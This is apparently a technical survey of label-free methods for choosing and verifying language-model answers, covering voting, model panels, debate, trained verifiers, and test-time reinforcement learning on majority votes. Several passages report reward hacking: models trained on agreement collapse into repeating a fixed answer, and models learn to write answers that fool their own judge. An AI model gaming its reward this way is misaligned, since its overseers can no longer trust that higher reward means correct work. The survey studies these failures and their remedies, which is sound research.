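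The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This number tracked agreement with other answers nearly as closely as it tracked correctness, so weighting votes by it often reinforced the majority. Compared with a plain vote on BoolQ, a set of factual questions, confidence weighting raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 80.0% to 84.0% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 77.0% to 73.8%. The paper did not test scores based on token probabilities, such as DeepConf, so the result does not rule them out.

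They also tried the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. In their example, 80% of people wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but voters predict, on average, that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the vote instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses it. The rule works only if a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong.

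On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing almost any rule would have worked, though, because single answers from the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time. The exam's makers kept questions that leading models had failed, which makes shared mistakes unusually common.

Liu tested a different kind of panel on OlympiadBench, which contains olympiad-level problems, and MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates per problem, and three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The rule picks the candidate whose final answer matches the most panel members' answers, and breaks ties by how common the answer is among the 12 candidates.

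| Rule | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen scores its own candidates | 30.0% | 62.2% | 93.2% | 26.3% | 43.9% |
| Plurality vote over the pool | 36.7% | 65.4% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| Best of four trained verifiers | 56.7% | Not tested | 95.6% | 32.3% | Not tested |
| Agreement with the panel | 56.7% | 72.6% | 96.6% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
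| Oracle | 56.7% | 79.1% | 98.6% | 53.0% | 48.9% |

The panel clearly beat three of the four trained verifiers on MATH500. Its lead over the best verifier was within noise on both MATH500 and GPQA, and the two tied on AIME 2024. The panel needed no labels of its own, but three other models had to solve every problem.

Much of the AIME result comes from the panel's own ability to solve the problems. When the four models answered directly, their most common answer was right on 70.0% of the problems, while Qwen's pool contained a correct answer for only 56.7%. A developer would have gotten more problems right by returning the panel's answer than by selecting one of Qwen's.

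Liu separated the effect of variety from that of ability by comparing panels of different models with repeated samples from each model, keeping panel size and average accuracy the same. Using different models added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

| | Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Liu |
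|---|---|---|
| Questions | Yes-or-no questions on facts, common sense, expert topics and forecasts | Mostly mathematics, plus science and general knowledge |
| Models | Five open-weight models, from 4 to 235 billion parameters | Four large models from different companies |
| Votes per question | 25 from each model | One from each panel member |
| Correlation between models | Up to 0.35 when choosing letters after random text | 0.47 between errors on benchmark questions |

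Error correlation alone does not explain the conflict. Errors were more correlated among Liu's models than among the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, yet agreement between Liu's models was useful. Liu did find less correlation between models from different families (0.47) than between models from the same family (0.52) or samples from the same model (0.68). The figure of 0.35 is not comparable because it measures matching choices rather than shared errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, so there was no correct answer. Some pairs of models still chose the same letter more often than their individual letter preferences would predict, so shared facts are not the only cause of correlation.

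The form of the answer probably matters more. Two models can both miss a mathematics problem but give different answers, in which case their errors do not add up to a majority. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer is the same. Liu expresses this with a simple model in which each wrong answer has a chance s of being the common mistake:

chance that M models agree on a wrong answer = chance that all M are wrong × s^M

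On yes-or-no questions, s is 1, so four models that are all wrong always agree. If s is 0.5, they agree in only 1 of 16 such cases.

Liu's results fit this explanation. The four models all agreed on a wrong answer for 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, but for none of the 60 AIME problems. When they all agreed, they were right on 99.5% of MATH500 problems but only 70.2% of MMLU-Pro questions. A system can therefore use unanimity to decide when to answer in mathematics, but unanimity is a poor guarantee of correctness elsewhere.

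On six GPQA questions, the models' unanimous answer was marked wrong, twice because of marking errors. In most of the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption, such as giving energy per mole where the reference gave it per gram.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that combining answers works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong ones. That can't fully explain it, because plain voting also works in mathematics, as in Park and colleagues' tests on AIME.

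Sample size explains some of the remaining difference. Liu's gain over a vote on MMLU-Pro was 2.4 points on 1,000 questions. Three of the benchmarks used by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had 100 questions each, with margins of error of about 9 points, so a gain of that size would have been too small to detect. The strength of the panels may also matter. A direct test would give one panel the same questions in both open and yes-or-no form, which neither paper did.

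### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If some judges are much better than others, giving the better ones more weight should help. Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed Weaver to estimate from very few labels how good each judge is.

Agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy. Suppose three judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike, and their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Judges 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time.

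Someone who knows only these three agreement rates can work backwards. If m is twice the agreement rate minus 1, the values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and:

accuracy of judge 1 = ½ + ½√(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃) = ½ + ½√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 90%

The calculation requires assuming that the judges are better than chance, because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

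Weaver applies a more general version of this idea:

1. It converts each judge's scores into accept or reject verdicts and drops judges that seem uninformative.
2. It uses labels for 1% of the test set to estimate the share of candidates that are correct.
3. It searches for true and false acceptance rates (t and f) that best reproduce how often each judge accepts and how often each pair gives each combination of verdicts.
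4. It combines the verdicts on each candidate into a probability of being correct, and returns the candidate with the highest probability. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by that judge's t/f, and each rejection by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They averaged the results over MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of academic questions.

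| Rule | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0% |
| Average score of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Plurality vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 100% |

Weaver also helped when all the models were small. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B and no judge above 8 billion parameters, it reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for a vote. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores, which kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the compute.

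These are among the strongest results for any nearly label-free method, but Weaver depends on labels beyond the 1% sample, because its reward models were trained on labelled or ranked answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explore grouping questions by their observed ratio of correct to incorrect candidates and fitting a separate model to each group. Computing that ratio requires labels for every question, so a result that relies on it would not be label-free.

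This matters most on GPQA, where Weaver scored 72.1%. The plain average of ten reward models scored 41.3%, and Iyengar reached only about 43% by picking the answer with the highest combined score from the same panel of judges. Something in Weaver's weighting adds about 30 points there, and a replication without correctness ratios would show how much of that gain depends on them.

### When the judges are copies

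The calculation above fails badly if judges make the same errors. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, while judges 2 and 3 are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 1 58% of the time. The formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and judge 1's at 58%.

Weaver assumes that judges' errors are independent once we know whether the answer is correct, so in principle it can go wrong when judges make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more judges helped less and less, and they attribute this partly to biases the judges share on hard examples.

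Truth discovery is the study of how to infer facts from conflicting sources without labels. Researchers first developed it for sources such as websites, which may copy from one another. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, adapted it to language models with a method called BP-TD:

1. It groups agents that run on the same base model or that agree unusually often, and divides one vote among the members of each group.
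2. It takes a weighted vote on every question.
3. It rates each agent by how well its answers match the results, then repeats the vote with those ratings until the answers settle.

Berti-Equille tested 13 agents built on five base models. Six agents used Llama 3.2 and scored 43% to 49% on MMLU, while four used Qwen2.5 and scored 76% to 83%. In a plain vote, the Llama agents could outvote the Qwen agents six to four. With one vote per base model, the two groups would tie and the other three agents would decide. BP-TD raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000.

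A variant that grouped agents by shared mistakes worked less well. It had to identify mistakes using the current estimate of the truth, so if a large group of copies was wrong, its answers became the estimate and the group appeared to make no errors.

Discounting copies can also discard good evidence. Across 2,852 smaller pools from four benchmarks, discounting helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when that group was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no label-free statistic that distinguished these cases. With just 20 labelled questions, choosing the single best agent beat every method of combining votes on three of the four benchmarks.

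Other methods model the dependence between judges more directly. Berti-Equille describes one family that uses patterns in pairs of answers, another that represents links between judges as a network, and a third, CARE, that tries to separate an answer's quality from other features that sway several judges at once. All still need some assumption about which patterns of agreement come from truth and which from shared error.

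### Debate

In debate, a judge reads arguments about an answer before deciding whether to accept it. This is meant to let a critic point out flaws that a weaker judge would miss alone. Huang and colleagues tested a different kind of discussion, in which copies of one model revised their answers, and found that it did worse than a vote.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the side defending the answer.

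The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong answers.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
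| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first result fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, so the size of the benefit depends on the wording.

Where debate helped, it reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. If half the candidates are correct and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones, cutting its false acceptance rate from 30% to 21% raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 75% to 81%. The experiments tested verdicts on single answers, not selection from a pool.

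The transcripts suggest why judges accept wrong answers. Judges were more likely to agree with an answer when they were given an argument for it, whether or not the answer was right. On the puzzles, they often adopted the strong model's interpretation of the rule and then checked the answer against that interpretation. On programming problems, they tended to take shortcuts instead of working through the code. A useful critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

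In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also mostly stopped checking the answers themselves. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized what each side had said.

A single opening critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. In the programming tests where debate had helped, replacing the critic with a second model that defended its own answer gave worse results. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, which requires labelled examples of the kind of task the system will handle.

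## Can training produce a better verifier, and can it do so without labels?

Training with labels produces a better verifier, although researchers have mostly tested these verifiers on the subject they were trained on. Training without labels often raises accuracy almost as fast at first, but if it goes on long enough, the model usually learns to agree with itself instead of answering correctly.

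### Rewarding correct verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and an update makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Developers usually reward correct answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded correct verdicts instead:

1. The model answers a batch of mathematics problems several times, and a program labels each answer by comparing it with the reference.
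2. The program discards unreadable answers and any problem that the model never solved. It then picks equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, spread over many problems.
3. The model reads a problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is correct. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the label.

Without the balance in step 2, a model that solved most problems could earn a high reward by accepting everything.

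Three Qwen2.5 models received this training, and separate copies received ordinary training in solving problems. The table shows how often each model then correctly judged whether a solution was right, using solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
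| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at judging solutions. The results for the two smaller models support this, but for the largest model the two kinds of training produced nearly equal results.

Learning to judge also helped the models solve problems. Across six benchmarks, the largest model averaged 38.4% after training only to judge and 38.9% after training only to solve. The model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 40.3%.

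The benefit for selection was much smaller. Adding the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts to a plurality vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, but did not change it on Minerva. Before training, adding the verdicts had lowered accuracy on Minerva by 3.6 points.

Singh and colleagues trained a model to judge candidates in pairs, as their tournament requires. In their method, V1-PairRL, Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes several programs for each problem, the method labels them by running tests, and the model scores them two at a time. The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, with a target of 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for each score is 1 minus its distance from the target, or 0 if that distance is more than 0.2, and the pair's reward is the average of the two. For example, scores of 0.9 for a correct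 program and 0.3 for a wrong one give a reward of (0.9 + 0)/2, or 0.45.

Without the cut-off at 0.2, the model learned to give every program a safe middling score. A second safeguard restricts the training to pairs with at least one correct program. Otherwise, the model could earn reward by writing empty programs and rejecting them.

With 16 candidates per problem, V1-PairRL reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time. Compared with ordinary training, V1-PairRL raised the accuracy of a single program by 2.7 to 2.9 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. It led the ordinarily trained model by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench when the tournament selected programs for both. Better candidates could account for most of that lead, so the gain from better judging may be small.

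Training the judge on programs from the current model also worked better than training it on programs the original model had written in advance.

### Does the skill carry over to subjects without labels?

Neither experiment tested whether a trained judge can assess answers to a different kind of question, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, and Singh and colleagues on code. The results on DeepSeek's solutions show that a trained judge can assess another model's answers, but the questions were of the same kind as those in its training.

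Older evidence suggests that the skill carries over only partly. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on trivia to predict its own success was poorly calibrated on mathematics and code. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models with no special training in judging gained by discarding answers they judged wrong. Most medium and large models gained on grade-school mathematics, but Qwen-2 models of every size gained less than one point on factual questions.

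The results on small Sudoku puzzles were more surprising. Checking a grid is much easier than filling it in, yet only the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, gained anything. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that training text contains many checked mathematics solutions but few checked Sudoku grids. If so, a judge trained on mathematics may not be able to check other work, even when the check is simple. A developer would need at least a few labels from the new subject to find out whether it can.

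### The plurality answer as the reward

A developer with no labels can create them by majority vote. For each question, the model writes a pool of candidates, a program finds the most common final answer, and every candidate with that answer gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. After each update, the process repeats with the updated model. *TTRL* (2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning, because it can train a model on the test questions themselves.

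Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared training on this reward with training on true labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 32 candidates per problem, and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. Training on the vote roughly doubled the original model's accuracy at its peak. Peak accuracy was about as high as with true labels for two of the three training sets, and about three quarters as high for the third, a harder set called DAPO.

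### Why accuracy rises at first

Training on the vote makes single answers more like the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens to p, the probability that a sample gives the most common answer. If one round of training ran to completion, p would become:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. At β = 1, the odds of the common answer grow by a factor of about 2.7 each round, so a probability of 40% becomes 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates shift the probability in the same direction, but by less. The accuracy of single samples approaches that of the vote when the common answer is correct, but if the common answer is wrong, the correct answer disappears at the same rate.

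A model can also improve on its original vote, which this doesn't explain. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a result from *TTRL* in which the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

Their explanation is that problems share the same model parameters. In a typical batch, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems. Correct labels tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while the effects of wrong labels mostly cancel out because they push in unrelated directions.

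Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the update from the vote with the update from true labels. They measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, and corrected it for sampling noise. It was about 1 for all five models they tested. They then corrupted the true labels in two ways:

| How they corrupted the labels | Share of rewards wrong | Cosine with the true update |
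|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | About 1 |
| By a shared rule based on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| By the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |

Random label errors barely changed the direction of training, but errors that followed a common pattern eventually reversed it. Training on labels from the vote should therefore fail on widely shared misconceptions, because the wrong labels there follow a common pattern.

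He and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a small model on one problem at a time and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Training on problems where it preferred a wrong answer still corrected its answers to two other problems.

Even before anything goes wrong, labels keep an advantage. After 20 steps of training, Wilson and colleagues measured these results on MATH500:

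| Reward | Gain for a single sample | Gain for a vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True labels | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on the vote achieved nine tenths of the gain for single samples but only about a quarter for the vote. A system that already draws 64 samples and votes would therefore benefit little from this training.

### How agreement replaces correctness

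The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can maximize it by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues found that their model eventually came close to this on DAPO, writing almost random text followed by a fixed final answer, whatever the problem.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed another such run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in which the model came to answer "1" almost every time. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. Shared errors of this kind do not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, too few to see such a collapse, but over nine of those steps the errors were already adding up slightly faster than chance would predict.

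The next table shows how several runs progressed. The first two are from Shafayat and colleagues, and the rest are from He and colleagues, who used a smaller model.

| Training problems | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| MATH, 12,000 problems | Matched training on labels, then collapsed after more than two passes through the data |
| DAPO, about 17,400 problems | Peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell, while training on labels kept improving |
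| DAPO, with the most stable settings found | Collapsed after about 1,000 steps |
| 512 or more problems from DAPO | Declined within 600 steps |
| 32 or 128 problems from DAPO | Remained stable for 600 steps |

Rewards based on token probabilities also fail. He et al. found that rewarding an answer's total probability led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Rewarding self-certainty led to a slow decline, as the vote did.

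The starting model affects how soon the collapse comes. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output stayed stable throughout. Models that lasted longer gained more from later training on true labels, so He and colleagues propose the collapse step as a label-free way to choose a model for training. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones, which takes labels to check. A sudden jump in agreement may work as a substitute, since Shafayat and colleagues saw one just as accuracy collapsed.

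### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on different test sets, so labels for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to choose when to stop.

They also tried two changes to the training itself:

- They took the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. This kept training stable, with about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues are less favorable to fixed votes, which in their tests were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the useful update.
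- They kept only the third of the problems with the strongest agreement, which requires no labels. The model went on improving through three passes and did about as well as one trained with labels on all of DAPO.

Training on few problems also helps, even when the votes are bad. He et al. picked 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's votes were wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They think the model memorizes answers to a small set without changing its general behavior much. This makes the method safer for adapting to a short test than for training on a large collection.

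Other methods change the reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks updates to the final answer's tokens, so the reward can change the reasoning but cannot directly make an answer such as "1" more likely. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the most common answer only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the vote keeps only one of dozens of candidates and discards what the others could contribute.

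None of these changes can detect when a large, stable majority is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A small pool may happen to produce the wrong winner, or the model's most probable answer may itself be wrong. Their method makes updates more cautious when the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests, but it addresses only the first source of error. The second generally can't be identified without outside information, for the same reason that no rule could settle the bridge's opening date from the model's answers alone.

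Outside information can come from tools or from people. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks candidates with tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains true labels for selected questions. In a preliminary test with a fixed labelling budget, correcting the wrong votes that most distorted the reward worked well, while other ways of choosing which votes to correct still ended in collapse.

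### Training on the model's own verdicts

A model can also train on answers it has judged correct, which doesn't require the answers to match one another. In *Mind the Gap*, an early study of this, Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models answer grade-school problems, keep the answers they accepted, train on those and repeat. After each round, the researchers measured the accuracy of the accepted answers minus that of all answers, which Lu and colleagues call verifier gain.

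The gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. By then, the accepted answers were hardly more accurate than the full set, so the models could learn little from further filtering. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. The models were probably rejecting rare correct answers and settling on common wrong ones.

Later work suggests that this limit depends on how the judge works and whether it learns too. V1-PairRL uses labels to keep training the judge as the candidates change. He et al. trained a model without labels on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using the model's verdicts on its own solutions as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but they later recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising.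 An instruction-tuned version of the model went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. Countdown is a favorable case because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic.

A model can exploit a judge's verdicts much more easily when the judge considers only whether an answer looks right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts on grade-school mathematics. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the new wrong answers, and requiring several judges to agree did not solve the problem.

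Zhou found that a judge is much harder to fool if it solves the problem first and accepts a candidate only when the two answers match. Such a judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake independently, so:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong candidates. It accepted only about 1%, because two wrong answers often differ. When a prompt merely told the judge to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of wrong candidates. That is far above the 7% limit, so the candidate must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

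Using the independent judge as the reward kept the false acceptances from growing, but the model's accuracy stayed flat. The test also favored the judge, because Zhou had the model answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%, while the same model could solve almost all the problems when judging. In a test on programs, solving each problem before judging made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

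A judge of this kind is similar to voting, because it accepts answers that match its own attempt. It therefore shares two limits with voting. It accepts a wrong answer when the judge and the solver make the same mistake, and it works only when a program can tell whether two answers match.

### Judgments from consistency alone

Another approach looks for judgments that fit together, without assuming that the most common answer is right. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looks for them in a model's hidden states:

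1. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no".
2. It records the model's hidden state for each statement and subtracts the average for all "yes" or all "no" statements, so that the word itself is less of a clue.
3. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to give each statement a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero.

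For each question, the probe minimises

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. An undecided 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25. Nothing in the formula refers to a label.

Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about 4 points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. A probe trained on true labels did better still. The method also doesn't determine which side means "true", because swapping every p₁ with its p₂ gives the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading was more accurate, a choice that requires at least a little outside information.

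The main objection is that many features are as consistent as truth. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of words, and "no" a probability of 1 when the number is odd. Its loss is zero on every question, though its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of film reviews, the probe often learned to distinguish the two words instead of positive and negative reviews. A probe can therefore have a low loss without having found truth. In practice, it tends to find whatever feature stands out most in the hidden states.

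Internal Coherence Maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025), asks more of the labels. It searches for a full set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. One example of a contradiction is marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck. The model then trains on the finished labels.

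This matched training on true labels for judging GSM8K solutions and TruthfulQA answers. It beat training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two chatbot responses was better. The GSM8K result is directly relevant to selection because a model learned to verify solutions about as well without labels as with them.

The result probably depends on the model already having a clear notion of a correct solution. Wen and colleagues also tried an arbitrary preference, for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance because that preference didn't stand out to the model. The method could also choose wrong labels where a popular misconception is more prominent in the model than the truth, since labels based on the misconception might predict one another just as well.

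## How are proofs, code and agents' work selected without an answer key?

Systems choose among proofs, programs and agents' work by having a model judge them, running tests or using a formal proof checker. Voting works poorly because two correct outputs rarely match. Model judges accept many flawed proofs and failed runs, and tests miss bugs that their inputs don't trigger. A proof checker can match oracle selection, but only if the proofs are written in its formal language and someone has stated the theorem correctly.

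### Votes that split

Suppose a web agent is looking for a product in an online shop. It types a sensible search 60% of the time, using one of six wordings with a 10% chance each. The other 40% of the time, it clicks the same wrong link. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost always picks the wrong link because that is the most common output.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting at every step of a web task. gpt-oss-120b proposed several next actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a box. A language model grouped the actions that meant the same thing, and the agent carried out the action with the most votes.

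| Actions sampled per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, sampling twenty actions and voting among them, instead of sampling one, cut the number of successes from about 68 to 45 and used 21 times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues think the votes probably split among actions that had the same meaning but different text, and the grouping step presumably failed to merge them. Each figure comes from a single run, with a language model judging success, but accuracy fell each time the number of sampled actions increased.

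Online-Mind2Web tasks are also longer, averaging 17.4 steps compared with 8 to 12 on WebArena-Lite, so a small drop in accuracy per step reduces task completion more. If an agent chose correctly at 95% of steps and could never undo a mistake, it would finish 42% of 17-step tasks. At 93%, it would finish 29%.

Lee and colleagues got better results by replacing the vote with a judgment. They showed the same model one example of each distinct action, with its vote count, and asked it to choose. With five candidates per step, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, and a vote among ten such judgments raised it to 30.7%. Selecting actions by DeepConf's confidence scores reached at most 24.7%.

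On WebArena-Lite, ten judgments raised success from 42.4% to 44.6%, but twenty judgments lowered it to 42.0%. The judge sometimes overruled a correct action that nearly all the samples had proposed. Lee and colleagues therefore developed CATTS, which calls the judge only when the samples' votes are divided. It beat plain voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step.

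Nobody can compute an oracle gap for the individual steps in these tests, because the labels cover only whole tasks.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same conclusion, whether or not the argument is valid, so voting on final answers can't pick out a valid proof and a grader has to read the arguments.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as graders of proofs that other language models had written for olympiad-level problems. Human experts had also graded the proofs, and in two of the three datasets a proof counted as correct only if it had earned the full 7 points.

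The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Averaged over three prompts, it ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a grader makes both kinds of error equally often, these figures have the following effect on selection:

| Share of candidate proofs that are correct | Accuracy of accepted proofs, Qwen3.5-35B | Accuracy of accepted proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
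|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 88% |
| 5% | 15% | 27% |

Even the better grader would therefore be a poor selector on problems that the proof-writing model rarely solves.

The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Prompting GPT-5.2 to check proofs strictly, step by step, lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader working line by line may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

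Smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often than the two frontier models, by 13.3 points on average. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points on average. Models that accepted flawed proofs tended to fail in two ways. Some repeated the flawed step and declared it valid. Others filled a gap with their own argument and then accepted the proof as though its author had supplied the missing step.

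One prompt used the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent search for more prompts of this kind, and found twelve that together let gpt-oss-120b catch nearly all of 140 known errors. With the strictest single prompt, it caught 108. But prompts that help a model find errors also lead it to report errors that aren't there, and with these prompts it rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

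A more balanced method makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favorable. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and let Qwen3.5-35B match the frontier models on some datasets. The method needs no labels to grade a new proof, but the search for the prompts and threshold used several hundred expert-graded proofs.

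### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

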